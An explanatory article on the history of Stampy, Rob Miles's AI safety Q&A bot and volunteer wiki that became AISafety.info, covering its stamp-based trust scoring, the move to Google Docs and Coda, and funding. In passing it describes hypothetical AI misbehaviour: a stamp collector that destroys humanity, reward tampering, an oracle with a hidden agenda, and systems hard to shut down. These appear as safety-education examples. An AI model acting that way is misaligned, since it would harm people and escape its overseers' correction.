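# Stampy: the AI safety wiki and Discord bot that became AISafety.info

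## What was Stampy, and how did the Discord bot work?

Stampy is a volunteer project that answers questions about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It is named after a bot, a program that reads and posts messages, on Robert Miles's server, a community's group of channels on the chat service Discord. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want and do no great harm. The bot posted viewers' YouTube questions to the server and members' answers back to YouTube. The same community later wrote a wiki of questions and answers, and the project's answers now appear on the website AISafety.info.

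Miles took a degree in computer science at the University of Nottingham and then began a doctorate in AI. He had come to think that machines with general intelligence would probably arrive in his lifetime and that this would go badly by default, and a doctorate seemed the obvious training for working on the problem. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an interview from August 2025, the podcast host Shapira says that Miles left the doctorate in 2011 to concentrate on explaining AI safety. Miles describes a more gradual change in the same interview. He appeared in videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, found that he was good at it, and eventually saw that he could make a living this way. When he started his own channel, Computerphile's viewers followed him, and he thinks he had a thousand subscribers before the channel had a thousand views. He had also spent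 a lot of time on Reddit answering strangers' questions about science and computing, and he credits that repetition with teaching him where people get lost.

Success made the habit hard to keep up. In *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, a Clearer Thinking podcast interview published on 23 May 2021, Miles said that viewers constantly asked questions under his videos and that he had no time to answer each one well. By his own account, he worked slowly. He wanted every video to be the best on its subject and sometimes threw one away half made. Donations through Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund meant he didn't have to chase views, but they did not give him more time.

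It bothered Miles just as much that people enjoyed a video and then went on with their lives, because the channel offered them nothing further to do. YouTube's comment section had weak threading and no good way to keep track of a conversation. So he opened a Discord server, at first only for his Patreon supporters, about a hundred people, and hoped to let in more without lowering the quality of the discussion. Some members had already split off to start projects together.

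One of the organisers there goes by the name plex. On the funding platform Manifund, aisafety.info describes plex as having more than ten years' experience managing communities and as "the glue holding the project together". Newcomers wrote to plex for an invitation to the server.

### The name and the start date

The name comes from an eight-minute Computerphile episode about a "deadly stamp collector", which TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI* (2020), an entry in an online television catalogue, dates to 17 June 2015. In it, Miles imagines a machine with an internet connection, a very accurate model of the world and one goal, to collect as many stamps as possible. The machine predicts how many stamps each message it could send would bring in, and sends the one that scores highest. Buying stamps at online auctions scores fairly well, but taking over the world's printers scores better.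 The best plans leave no people alive, because people, like stamps, are made largely of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and can be turned into stamps. The harm requires no malice, only a very capable machine pursuing a goal that leaves out everything except stamps. Miles uses the example to argue against assuming that a general AI would think and want as humans do. The Discord bot counts stamps, which are small pictures that members click, as a joking reference to the video.

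The bot's start date is less clear. Its code repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, reportedly dates from September 2020. In the May 2021 interview, Miles described the server as something he had "just recently started", but podcasts can come out months after recording, and he expected to have opened the server to more people by the time this one was published. In its fundraising appeal from about autumn 2023, aisafety.info wrote that plex had been with the project for two and a half years, or since about spring 2021.

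These dates probably refer to different events, so they don't necessarily conflict. The most likely inference is that work on the code began in autumn 2020, for a small server of paying supporters, and that plex began helping to turn the bot into an organised project about half a year later. A repository's date also shows when someone first stored code there, which may not be when the bot first posted.

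### From YouTube to Discord and back

Miles described the bot's main job to Clearer Thinking in enough detail to lay it out in order:

1. The bot looked through the comments under Miles's videos for questions.
2. Every few hours it posted one of them in a channel on the Discord server.
3. Members, some of them much more expert than others, argued over the answer until they had settled on one.
4. A member posted the reply and told the bot, by name, to send it.
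5. Other members who thought the reply good enough clicked a stamp under it. Once the stamps reached a set total, the bot posted the reply on YouTube beneath the original question.

The last step exists because the replies went out in what Miles called a "semi-official way". A stranger who asks a question on his channel and gets an answer from his bot will reasonably assume he approved it. The bot existed because Miles lacked time, so he could not check every reply himself. He also did not want just anyone on the server to be able to send one, so he needed a way to delegate the checking as well as the writing.

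A stranger's question arrived every few hours, and members had to work out what they thought before they could answer it. Miles said this had also been a really great source of conversation for the server. But he had built the bot himself, and he was speaking at an early stage about a group of about a hundred people keen enough to pay for his videos. He did not say how many replies the bot had sent or what the people who asked thought of them.

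### How the bot chose what to do

Posting replies was one of the bot's several tasks, and members also wrote many messages that had nothing to do with it. The code in its repository uses a kind of auction to decide which part of the program, if any, should handle each message.

The bot's code is divided into modules, each with its own task. When a message arrives, the main program passes it to every module. Each module can return a bid, which contains a confidence score for whether the message belongs to that module and either a finished reply or a function that would produce one. The main program picks the bid with the highest score and posts its reply, running the function first if there is one. Slow work, such as querying an outside service, can therefore wait until the program has chosen a module.

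In a hypothetical example, a member writes, "Stampy, post this response." The module for YouTube replies matches the wording and returns a high number. A module that searches for definitions could treat the sentence as a search, but it returns a low number because the fit is poor. A module that only responds to greetings returns nothing. The first module handles the message because its number is the highest, and the other two modules need no information about it.

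This is a sensible design for a volunteer project because people can write a new module without understanding the rest of the program. The drawback is that each author picks the confidence numbers by hand. If an author sets them too high, the module can take messages that another would have handled better, and only the author's restraint or a reviewer can prevent this.

### What a stamp was worth

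Miles made the weight of a stamp depend on the score of the member who gave it. Otherwise, anyone could have pushed a bad reply through by bringing friends. A member's score came from the stamps that other people had put on that member's own replies, so people who wrote replies that others thought worth sending got more say over which replies to send.

The definition is circular, since everyone's score depends on everyone else's. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, compared it to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. Miles agreed that it was the same idea. The scores can still be calculated because each one is a sum of fixed shares of other scores, which gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve all at once. The bot solved them with NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical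 work. Miles fixed his own score at 1 as a reference point for the others.

A small example shows the mechanism. It is an illustration, and the share that voters pass on, one half, is an assumption and not a figure from Miles. Suppose that each voter passes on half of his or her own score, split among other members in proportion to the stamps given to each:

score of a member = ½ × the sum, over all voters, of (the voter's score × the fraction of the voter's stamps that went to this member)

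Miles has given three stamps to B and one to C. B has given stamps only to C, and C has given none. Then:

B = ½ × 1 × ¾ = 0.375

C = (½ × 1 × ¼) + (½ × 0.375 × 1) = 0.125 + 0.1875 = 0.3125

C got only one of Miles's four stamps but scores close behind B, because Miles trusts B and B thinks well of C. If a reply needed stamps worth 0.6, one stamp from Miles would be enough, as would one each from B and C (0.6875 together), but a stamp from B or C alone would not.

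Now let C give stamps too, all of them to B. Neither score can be worked out first any longer, and the two equations need solving together:

B = 0.375 + ½C

C = 0.125 + ½B

The solution is B = 0.583 and C = 0.417. Both have gained by stamping each other, which looks like a flaw, though a limited one. Under the rule of one half, the scores of all members other than Miles can never total more than 1, however they trade stamps, and the scores of B and C already total 1.

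The scheme's main strength is its resistance to outsiders. Suppose D and E join the server and stamp only each other's replies. Their equations are D = ½E and E = ½D, and the only solution is zero for both. Twenty accounts belonging to one person would also score zero if they stamped only each other. Weight enters the system only through Miles and spreads through stamps, so new accounts can gain weight only if someone who already has some stamps their replies. Even then, the damage is limited. If C gave all his stamps to D instead of B in the first version of the example, D would rise to about 0.208 and E to about 0.104. Their combined score would be 0.3125, equal to C's.

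Miles told Clearer Thinking that he was not sure the fixed score was strictly necessary. That depends on the share that voters pass on. If they pass on half and nobody's score is fixed, the only solution is zero for everyone. If they pass on everything, the equations can determine the ratios between members' scores without a fixed one, provided that stamps link the whole group together. D and E's closed ring, however, could then have any score. Apart from the algebra, Miles wanted a fixed score because the YouTube channel was his and he wanted his own idea of a good response to be the standard.

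The general name for such a scheme is EigenKarma. "Karma" is what many online forums call the points that users collect from votes, and "eigen" comes from eigenvector, a set of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by a matrix (here the table of who voted for whom). People from the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist-inspired community in Vermont, based a cryptocurrency project on Miles's code. In early 2023, volunteers who worked with plex offered a prototype for forums in general. It put each user at the centre of their own network instead of using one fixed centre, so users saw different scores for the same people.

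### Judgement, trust and groupthink

One weakness of the system is that it counts a stamp of approval on one reply as trust in the author's judgement of other replies. Someone with poor judgement occasionally makes an excellent point, and a member who knows this has to choose between rewarding the point and limiting the author's influence. Miles assumed that people who write good answers can also recognise them. This is plausible for introductory questions about AI safety, but the calculation doesn't test it.

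Critics of EigenKarma have a broader worry about groupthink. They argue that if the moderators' trust determines what everyone sees, dissenting views disappear, and that if each reader's own trust determines it, opposing camps never see each other's views. In both cases, newcomers struggle to be heard because nobody trusts them yet.

Defenders answer that forums with ordinary votes also have gatekeeping and groupthink. They add that trust scores create a bubble only when a site uses them to hide things, not when it only displays them next to usernames. Some also say that a community sometimes wants a protected space, for instance when bots flood a forum or newcomers suddenly outnumber existing members. A forum could keep an unfiltered page beside the filtered one so that new people still have a way in.

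Stampy's version was always centred on Miles, so only the first half of the criticism applies. The scores favoured people Miles agreed with, then people they agreed with, and a correct answer that this group disliked would have had trouble reaching YouTube. But by Miles's description, the stamps controlled only what the bot sent out and removed nothing from the server. A member with a score of zero could still post an objection under a draft and persuade others to withhold their stamps. Miles had also set out to build in a bias towards his own judgement for replies that appeared under his videos with his apparent approval. The criticism would carry more weight against a reference work presented as representing a whole field.

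## How did volunteers write answers on Stampy's Wiki?

The volunteers hoped to make Stampy's Wiki a reference work where they could write an answer once, improve it later and link to it whenever the question came back. A reply under a YouTube video helps the person who asked and anyone who scrolls past, but the next viewer with the same question has to ask again. In an undated description of the platform, the project, which publishes its software under the name StampyAI, lists the intended readers as beginners and people at an intermediate level, including those who have only just heard of the field. The platform was meant to give them, in one place, an explanation of the alignment problem (how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and directions to the right part of the field if they want to work on it.

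### From question to page

The wiki ran on MediaWiki, the free software behind Wikipedia, with an extension called Semantic MediaWiki. An ordinary wiki page gives a program only one long text to work with. The extension lets editors attach labelled facts to a page, such as that it contains a question or that it answers the question on another page, so a program can fetch every page with a given label. This suits questions and answers, which come in pairs and lead to one another. Readers who learn why a machine might resist shutdown will often want to know next why nobody can simply unplug it, and a link can take them to that question.

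Volunteers wrote and organised the questions as well as the answers. It made sense to check whether the wiki already had a question before adding it, but people rarely word a question the same way twice. In a forum thread meant to supply the wiki, two people asked nearly the same thing in almost entirely different words. One asked what would stop a superintelligence from instantly "wireheading" itself, which means tampering with its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. The other asked why an agent wouldn't just change the line of code containing its loss function, the formula that scores a system's errors during training.

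A search for matching words would miss this, so the project offered a semantic search, which compares meanings. A model turns each question into a list of numbers so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program returns the stored questions with the closest lists. The search used TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and ran in the visitor's browser.

Contributors could rewrite each other's answers. MediaWiki keeps every earlier version of a page, so an editor can easily undo a bad change. The organisers called the standard version of an answer "canonical" and asked people on other forums to link to it instead of repeating the explanation. They also asked people to improve it so that all later readers would get the better version.

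One contributor's opinion was enough to add an answer to the wiki. Replies bound for YouTube needed enough stamps, but the organisers encouraged people to copy other people's answers from the forum threads to the wiki "if you think they're good". The regular editors and plex probably made the separate decision about which version to call canonical.

This is less of a problem for an open wiki than it was for the bot, because editors can fix a bad page the next day, while a bad reply on YouTube has already reached the person who asked. But someone has to come back and check the page. The later system moved the check to before changes went live. Visitors suggest changes in Google Docs and the project's editors review them, according to StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the documentation for the website's code.

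The wiki's content was available through a public API, a fixed set of commands that one program can use to request data from another, so people could get answers without visiting the wiki. The wiki stored the answers for the project's interactive question-and-answer site, then an unfinished prototype, and the Discord bot or an outsider's program could fetch the same text.

### Four students in Norway

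An early test of whether newcomers could do this work came from EA NTNU, a student group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Four members who were very new to AI each spent three hours a week for six weeks learning the subject and writing answers. That makes 72 hours in total if none of them missed a session.

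The students worked at the group's weekly sessions, where members met in person to do separate projects. EA NTNU reported that the students found this way of learning more engaging because the work had a purpose, and that they put in more effort as a result. This is plausible, since people who have to explain a subject to a stranger soon notice the steps they don't follow, which they could skip if they were only reading. Seeing how people used the system also inspired the developers to add features.

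Four volunteers aren't enough to support EA NTNU's further conclusion that anyone willing to learn could take on the project. All four were students at a university of science and technology who had already chosen to join a group of this sort. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of writing for the wiki from the effect of meeting every week to work in the same room. The evidence of learning was the students' own account of how engaged they had been. The group's report wasn't an outside evaluation either, since plex gave feedback on it and helped with the group's instructions for others.

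The trial did not measure the quality of the answers, which matters more for the wiki. Beginners may write better introductions than experts because they still remember what confused them. They may also repeat a mistake in clear, confident prose, and the next beginner won't notice it. A fairer test would have had experts grade the students' answers alongside other people's without knowing who wrote each one.

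EA NTNU still offered the trial as a model. Anyone could use the full project description, alone or as a group leader, and ask plex for an introductory call, so each new group would have taken some of plex's time before it started writing.

### The open question threads

The organisers also looked for material on forums where people already discussed AI safety. In 2022 they began posting roughly monthly threads on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and later on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Readers could ask anything about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including questions they feared would sound stupid. A LessWrong user, Aryeh Englander, had run a similar thread before, and the organisers reused some of his text with his permission. They announced that questions and answers from the threads would go into Stampy, and asked people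 to post only if they were happy with that.

Some of the rules in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]*, one of the later LessWrong threads, seem intended to collect text for a wiki. The organisers asked for one question per comment where possible, and asked people who already had an answer to their own question to post it separately as a reply. People could also ask about things they were fairly sure they knew, to hear how others would explain them. The organisers asked answerers to consider writing more than the question strictly needed, so that the text would also help people with similar questions.

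Some replies were nearly ready to use. One contributor to the first thread used a chess analogy to answer people who demand to know exactly how a smarter machine would defeat humanity. An amateur believes his favourite opening will beat Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's best player, because it has beaten every other amateur. He asks which move Carlsen could make against it. Nobody weaker than Carlsen can tell him, but they can still be confident that he will lose.

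The comparison explains why someone can predict defeat without knowing the winning move, but not how a machine would gain the means to win. Another contributor argued that people who build an AGI will want to use it for something, so they will eventually give it control over physical resources, and by then it may be hard to shut down. A good wiki answer would have needed both points.

Other exchanges needed much more editing. In the later LessWrong thread, someone asked why a "tool" or "oracle" AGI wouldn't be safe. An oracle in this sense only answers questions and takes no action in the world. The discussion then went through several turns:

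1. The person who asked noticed that people could obviously misuse an oracle, for instance to design a weapon, and changed the question to why one would be a catastrophic risk to mankind.
2. One reply was that if you ask an oracle what code to run to achieve some goal, the code will very probably be an AGI that acts on its own. The questioner wondered why it wouldn't be ordinary software, which should be easier to design and control.
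3. Someone else warned that an apparent oracle might be a system with a hidden agenda. The questioner asked why anyone would expect it to have one.
4. The same person conceded that a pure oracle could be fine, but added that it might still suggest a plan with harmful complications that were obvious to the oracle and not to its users.

An editor moving this exchange to the wiki would have had to choose which version of the question to keep. The last reply is the most useful because it doesn't depend on a malicious user or a deceptive machine, but it comes at the end of an argument about something else. Copying the first reply would have left out the questioner's objection, which many readers would share.

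Sometimes the participants never agreed. On the EA Forum, one person asked why alignment researchers concentrate on human values and ignore those of other animals. Several people answered that the hard part is aligning an AI with anyone's values at all, and that extending this to everyone else is comparatively easy. The questioner doubted it, because people's interests conflict so severely. Miles replied that even one person's wants conflict and are barely coherent, so a method that could properly satisfy one person would have solved most of the problem. The questioner remained unconvinced, arguing that many people would gladly use an AI to harm others, so an AI that faithfully served one of them would endanger everyone else.

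The two sides were partly talking about different things. Miles meant a demanding kind of alignment, in which the AI finds outcomes that satisfy all of a person's conflicting interests. He granted that a weaker kind, in which the AI spares its user and follows commands roughly as intended, would give a far worse result when extended to humanity. A wiki page could explain that distinction, but a short canonical answer that gave only the majority's view would have presented an open dispute as settled. Since the project drew its volunteers from Miles's community, his view was more likely to become the standard answer.

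In the first thread, the organisers called the project's appearance there a soft launch and wrote that it was not yet at the "send this to all your friends" stage. They still had a lot to write and wanted editors from the forums. The later LessWrong thread repeats the sentence about friends. Someone may simply have copied the old announcement, though the organisers apparently saw no reason to remove the sentence.

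By April 2023, the project's curated answers were in Google Docs and Coda, an online tool that combines documents with a database, as the slides for *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) show. The project called the site ready for another soft launch only after paid editors had worked on the material for two three-month periods. At that point, the site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*.

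### One store for many sites

plex wanted the wiki to serve more than one website. The idea came up when a LessWrong user who had seen Non-trivial, an online course for beginners, asked whether AI safety needed something similar or whether Stampy already filled the gap. plex thought there was room for both, and that a course could begin as a recommended path through Stampy's existing questions.

Readers could already share their exact position on the site by copying the page's address. According to StampyAI, part of the address records which questions the site should show as open, collapsed or related. plex expected the most demand for four paths: the basics of AI safety, whether the problem is real, how to help, and what the field looks like. Another website could list such paths and then enrich them.

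plex hoped that future projects would also use the wiki as their back end, where a site stores its content, for anything that fits a question-and-answer format. Each project could then build its own front end, the part that readers see. One other team was already interested. The volunteers would write an explanation once, and every site that fetched it through the API would show the same text, including any errors and later corrections.

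The LessWrong user agreed that this would avoid duplicated work but thought separate answers would be difficult to turn into a course. Most courses would correspond to a series of questions on the wiki, but they would also need transitions between points, and perhaps a metaphor or set of pictures used throughout, which the answers lack. Shorter answers are easier to reuse but take more work to join together. The advice in the question threads, however, favoured longer answers that covered several similar questions at once.

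The difficulty depends on how the questions connect. Suppose a course has ten answers. If readers take them in a fixed order, an author writes nine transitions, and each answer can assume the reader knows the earlier ones. If readers can go from any answer to any other, there are 90 possible transitions (10 × 9), too many to write, so every answer has to make sense by itself. The user suggested drafting an outline of topics, like a curriculum, partly to find out how often the wiki's questions formed long chains and how often they were densely linked.

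plex's plan could still work in a more limited form despite the objection. A course could keep its transitions and pictures on its own site and fetch only the explanations from the wiki, which may be what plex meant by enriching the paths. The course's author would still have to do much of the teaching and watch for wiki edits that broke the flow. plex said that even the simplest version, a link to a recommended path, could go ahead only "once we have content".

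## Why did the project replace the wiki with Google Docs and Coda?

The project had moved its content from the wiki to Google Docs and Coda by the time it had enough to launch. The organisers don't seem to have announced the change, so the evidence for when and why it happened comes from remarks they made about other things.

### The date of the move

The last clear sign of the wiki in use is an EA Forum thread from 1 November, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]* by robertskmiles (2022), in which Miles still invited people to improve "the content that's already on our wiki". By then the site had a more serious-looking version at Alignment.Wiki, and Miles expected the site to move again, to aisafety.info.

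plex wrote an undated comment to another writer on the same forum, wanting to reuse the writer's material for "Rob Miles's aisafety.info" and mentioning that "our backend is already in Google Docs". plex's list of comments appears to run from newest to oldest, and this one comes below another that people had linked to by 27 December 2022, so plex probably wrote it before then. It is probably also more recent than Miles's thread, in which aisafety.info was still a plan. If so, the project moved to Google Docs at some point in a period of about eight weeks at the end of 2022.

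The start of that period is less certain than the end. LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads*, an index of the series, dates the first question thread to 16 July 2022. The organisers reused parts of their announcements, so Miles may have copied an invitation that was already out of date. The volunteers may also have used both systems for a while as they gradually moved the answers. New contributors were working in Google Docs by early 2023. AI Safety Info, as the project was then called, took applications from writers until 6 March, and its instructions explain how to get access to documents but don't mention a wiki.

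### Stated and likely reasons

Neither plex nor Miles appears to have explained publicly why the project gave up the wiki. Nor do the developers or Steven Kaas, who organised writing events for the project as StevenK. The closest thing to a stated reason is in the setup instructions for the website's code, where StampyAI explains that the content comes from Google Docs so that visitors can suggest changes for editors to review.

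A developer wrote that note to help other developers and didn't compare Google Docs with the wiki, but it fits a weakness of wikis. A reader who finds a mistake on an ordinary wiki page can either change the page for everyone at once or leave a message on a separate discussion page. In Google Docs, the reader can type the correction into the text as a suggestion, which takes effect only if an editor accepts it. MediaWiki has extensions that hold edits for approval, so the wish for review can't fully explain the move. Familiarity may also have mattered, but this is an inference from the likelihood that many volunteers had already used Google Docs and few knew Semantic MediaWiki's markup.

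plex's comment to the other writer suggests another advantage. The writer could move existing files to a folder on Google Drive, where the project would give each one a "question-shaped title". The system would then pick them up, and the project's editors would keep them up to date. If the writer preferred to keep the originals separate, the project could work from copies. With the wiki, somebody would have had to paste in each text and repair its formatting. But plex was describing what the new system made possible, and didn't say that anyone had chosen it for this purpose.

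The evidence about Coda is weaker. plex called it "an incredibly powerful tool" and "absurdly easy to use", and admired how it combined a relational database (tables whose rows can refer to one another) with an editor and a scripting engine. But plex was discussing ea.domains, a list of unused web addresses that their owners offered to other projects. plex also probably wrote this after the move, since it comes higher in plex's list than the remark about Google Docs. The praise is therefore only a hint about why the project adopted Coda.

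The project's plans for paid writers may also have played a part, though none of the organisers gave this as a reason and the recruitment probably came after the move. AI Safety Info wanted up to five people to work full time on the answers and edit one another's drafts. If two people change the same passage of a MediaWiki page at once, the second to save has to merge the versions by hand, whereas Google Docs shows each person the other's edits as they are typed. Its sharing settings also suited how the project assigned responsibility. Anyone could suggest a change, authors could request edit access to their own documents, and contributors could earn edit access to all of them.

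Reviewing suggestions is the best-supported reason, because a developer named it as the purpose of using Google Docs. The organisers may have noticed the other benefits only afterwards.

### From a Google Doc to the website

The wiki used one program both for writing answers and for letting other programs retrieve them. The project then used Google Docs for writing and Coda for retrieval, so the volunteers had to connect the two. Coda can detect new files in Google Docs, but it doesn't import their text. StampyAI's *Stampy parser utils* explains that the developers filled this gap by writing a parser, a program that reads a document and converts it into a form other programs can use.

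An answer takes this route:

1. A writer drafts it in a Google Doc with the question as the title. Below the word "Related", the writer adds links to other questions, which the site will offer to anyone who opens this one.
2. Coda detects the document and adds a row to its table of answers. The row contains only metadata, meaning facts about the document, and none of the answer itself.
3. The parser fetches the document from Google, turns it into Markdown (a plain-text notation for headings, links and bold type) and writes the result into the row.
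4. The writer asks for comments on Discord by tagging a group of volunteers who give feedback. When the writer is confident in the answer, he or she tags the reviewers, who consider it for the site.
5. The website requests the answers through Coda's API. The site's code runs on the servers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages, and stores data there too, presumably so that it doesn't have to query Coda on every visit.

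A reader who thinks a sentence in an answer is wrong can click the edit button next to the answer and suggest a better sentence in the Google Doc that opens. For example, they could suggest a change to "What is corrigibility?", which is about AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. The suggestion doesn't immediately change the website. AI Safety Info told readers that they didn't need a Google account, but that suggestions made with one would appear under their name.

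An editor then accepts the suggestion, rejects it or replies. The developers can set the parser to post a notice on Discord when a document has unresolved comments, which makes a suggestion harder to overlook. If the editor accepts, the parser has to run again to copy the new sentence into Coda, and the site has to replace any older copy at Cloudflare before visitors see the change.

The site also sends some information back to Coda. When readers mark an answer as helpful, the site can increase a counter in the database. If their search finds nothing suitable, they can submit the question for somebody to answer. AI Safety Info (2023) encouraged readers that April to submit questions "no matter how basic or advanced". New questions go into a separate table.

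### The costs of the new system

Anyone can install MediaWiki on another server and load the old pages into it, but Google and Coda run their own services. Either company could change its terms, raise its prices or withdraw a feature the project needs. The developers knew about this risk. In the parser's instructions, StampyAI calls the steps for connecting to Google "quite complicated" and warns that they "may also change, since it's Google". The project also depends on Cloudflare, and on one person, because adding a web address to the site requires logging in to plex's Cloudflare account.

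These risks are easy to exaggerate. A wiki needs someone to run its server, install updates and delete spam, and volunteers may be glad to leave that work to companies. The text of each answer is in both Google Docs and Coda, so losing one service wouldn't necessarily destroy it. The links between answers, the review status and the counters would be harder to rebuild.

The number of parts is probably a bigger everyday burden. The parser needs one credential for Google and another for Coda, and the website needs its own Coda token (a secret code that identifies a program) and settings for Cloudflare. If the parser stops working, the site can keep showing old text while the documents look correct to their editors. A bug can also spoil the formatting of many answers at once, so the developers kept a sample document with every kind of formatting and a script that shows how a change to the parser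 would alter its output.

The project had less protection when a program wrote to the database. StampyAI warns that the counters have no test environment, so a developer who tries out the "helpful" button changes the live site. Adding new questions has the same problem, and StampyAI advises developers to enable write access for them only if they are working on the relevant feature.

The move also made it harder for outside developers to reuse the answers. The wiki had a public API, and plex hoped that many websites would use it to draw on one store of answers. Developers now have to request access on Discord to read the Coda database with a program. Ordinary contributors could still browse a list of the questions on Coda, and other websites could embed the question-and-answer interface without its header and footer, choosing a light or dark theme and whether to show the opening questions.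 Embedding is enough for a site that wants to display Stampy's answers as they are, but a course that wanted to fetch only single explanations would need access to the data.

Writers had extra steps to go through before they started an answer. In June 2023 the project held a write-a-thon, a weekend event for drafting answers. In *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon*, StevenK (2023) advised people with a new question to check with him or on Discord first, in case it didn't fit the site. If the question had no document, participants had to ask for one. They then registered as its main author in a table and in a comment on the document, so that two people wouldn't write the same answer.

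The organisers expected this to put some people off. In its instructions for the event, AI Safety Info offered a separate folder where participants could write freely if getting a document accepted was "a blocker", and fit the answer into the system later. This was a sensible workaround for one weekend, but somebody would have to move the drafts afterwards.

The new system also changed who decided what the public read. With the Discord bot, members had decided by giving stamps, and on the wiki a single contributor could publish an answer. Now a new answer needed a reviewer, and someone with edit access had to accept a stranger's correction. Stamps alone no longer got an answer published, but AI Safety Info still used them and the EigenKarma scores as a partial measure of how helpful applicants for paid editor posts had been to other writers.

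Review before publication makes sense for introductory material on a disputed subject, especially when beginners write some of the drafts. But suggestions may wait for weeks, and editors may reject views they don't share. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if either happened, because Google Docs shows a document's version history only to people who can edit it, while MediaWiki normally shows every reader who changed a page and when. People with edit access to a published document can also apparently change its text without review, so the system relies on the project having chosen them well.

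### AI Impacts moved to a wiki

A few months after Stampy's volunteers left their wiki, another group that researches the future of AI adopted one. AI Impacts (2023) announced in its January to March newsletter that all its research pages were now on the AI Impacts Wiki. Unlike Stampy's organisers, it gave its reasons. The pages had "always been wiki-like", since they were reference pages that the group arranged by topic and kept updating. It said an actual wiki would show readers what kind of pages they were and make them easier to use and maintain.

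The group chose DokuWiki, a free program that stores pages as plain text files and doesn't need a database. The pages listed in AI Impacts' *Sitemap* cover subjects such as AI timelines, arguments for AI risk and the speed of a transition to advanced AI. Readers can open old revisions and see recent changes. AI Impacts still used a commercial service for its blog, which it moved to Substack, a newsletter platform, at about the same time, partly so that people could subscribe easily.

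AI Impacts had a research team and invited the public to comment on the wiki through a feedback form or under the blog post. The researchers probably wrote most of the pages themselves, so they had little need for a system for separating the public's good edits from its mistakes. Stampy, by contrast, depended on newcomers and asked every reader to propose improvements.

They also differed in where people read the results. AI Impacts readers opened the wiki itself, so researchers edited the same pages that readers saw. Stampy's readers used a separate website with its own search and expanding questions, and could read dozens of answers without visiting the wiki. For these readers, the wiki only stored the answers, so the project could replace it without removing anything they used.

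This explains why both choices could be reasonable, but not whether either one worked. Judging that would require comparing how many corrections arrived before and after each move, how long editors took to deal with them, and how many mistakes remained, but neither group seems to have published such figures. AI Impacts found the wiki format suitable for reference pages about AI in the same winter, which is evidence against the idea that Stampy had to leave its wiki because wikis were out of date.

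## What did the rebuilt site, AISafety.info, achieve?

Visitors to AISafety.info saw a page of questions, which the volunteers had designed to avoid an old problem with lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs). When AISafety.info advertised its first paid positions for writers in early 2023, it complained that an FAQ tends to be "too long so you can't find your question" or "too short so it doesn't answer your question". The problem is acute in AI safety because some newcomers want to know what a superintelligence is, while others have a specific objection and don't want to read definitions.

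The site opened with a few example questions. When a reader clicked one, its answer unfolded in place and related questions appeared on the page. Opening one of those brought up more. If, for illustration, the page started with ten questions and each answer added three, a reader could reach any of 130 answers (10 + 30 + 90) within three clicks, but the page would list only 19 questions after those clicks. The real total would be smaller, because different answers can lead to the same question. Readers who arrived with their own question could use the search, which compared meanings, as the wiki's search had.

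The organisers also heard that a site called Stampy would not seem credible enough to serious people. So in 2022 the volunteers built a plainer version of the front end, Alignment.Wiki, and soon moved it to aisafety.info. This took fairly little work, since both versions could use the same stored answers. The volunteers also kept the old look. AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 3* (2023), a roundup of answers from that May, describes Stampy as the site's "more playful clone".

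### Paid writers, volunteer programmers

People worked on the project in their free time until 2023, when the Distillation Fellowship began paying writers to turn scattered or technical material into short, clear explanations. The first round offered up to five people $2,500 a month each for three months of full-time editing. Fellows were to work with one another and with Miles. Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens funded the fellowship after Rick Schwall, of that organization, approached the project.

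The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for more writers. Its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a grant of $54,962 to Miles in March 2023 for additional fellows. At the advertised rate, that would pay for about 22 months of one person's work. The fund had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because it had less money to give, so this grant had to meet a higher standard than earlier ones. But the report gives the grant only one line and doesn't assess the project.

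By autumn 2023, aisafety.info had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, all for fellowships. Two rounds of five fellows would have cost $75,000 at most. The team described a group of five to ten people, so some of the difference probably paid for extra fellows, and some may not have been spent yet. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for a further round.

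The team had also asked Lightspeed for a larger sum to pay developers, but Lightspeed had not accepted that application. An application to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, was still pending. In the meantime, the grants paid people to improve the answers, but the website still depended on developers working in their spare time.

### The soft launch and its critics

After two rounds of fellowships, the team invited readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum to look for faults in the site. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* appeared in autumn 2023, shortly before a writing event that began on 6 October. Dividing the whole $100,000 by the 280 answers then live gives about $360 per answer, but this figure is too crude to judge the spending by, because volunteers had written some of the material before anyone was paid and the hundreds of drafts also took work.

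The team most wanted feedback on factual and logical errors, especially subtle ones, and then on missing information and hard-to-follow passages. It planned a full launch, with a video for Miles's large YouTube audience, once it was confident in the answers.

One reader, who said they were not an AI expert, got stuck almost immediately. The first sentence of the introduction described AI systems as "increasingly capable", and the reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The second sentence mentioned superhuman skill without explaining how a machine might acquire it, and the third moved on to human extinction. The reader thought that someone with no background would give up there.

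The team accepted the criticism. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* explains that writers of a text for all audiences have to trade off gaps in reasoning, excessive length and limited coverage. In this case, they thought there was room for a bit more text and some links. The same reader disliked the dotted underlines that marked every appearance of a glossary term, and would have defined only the first. The team found this reasonable, but worried that people who came across a term later on the page might not realise it had been defined earlier.

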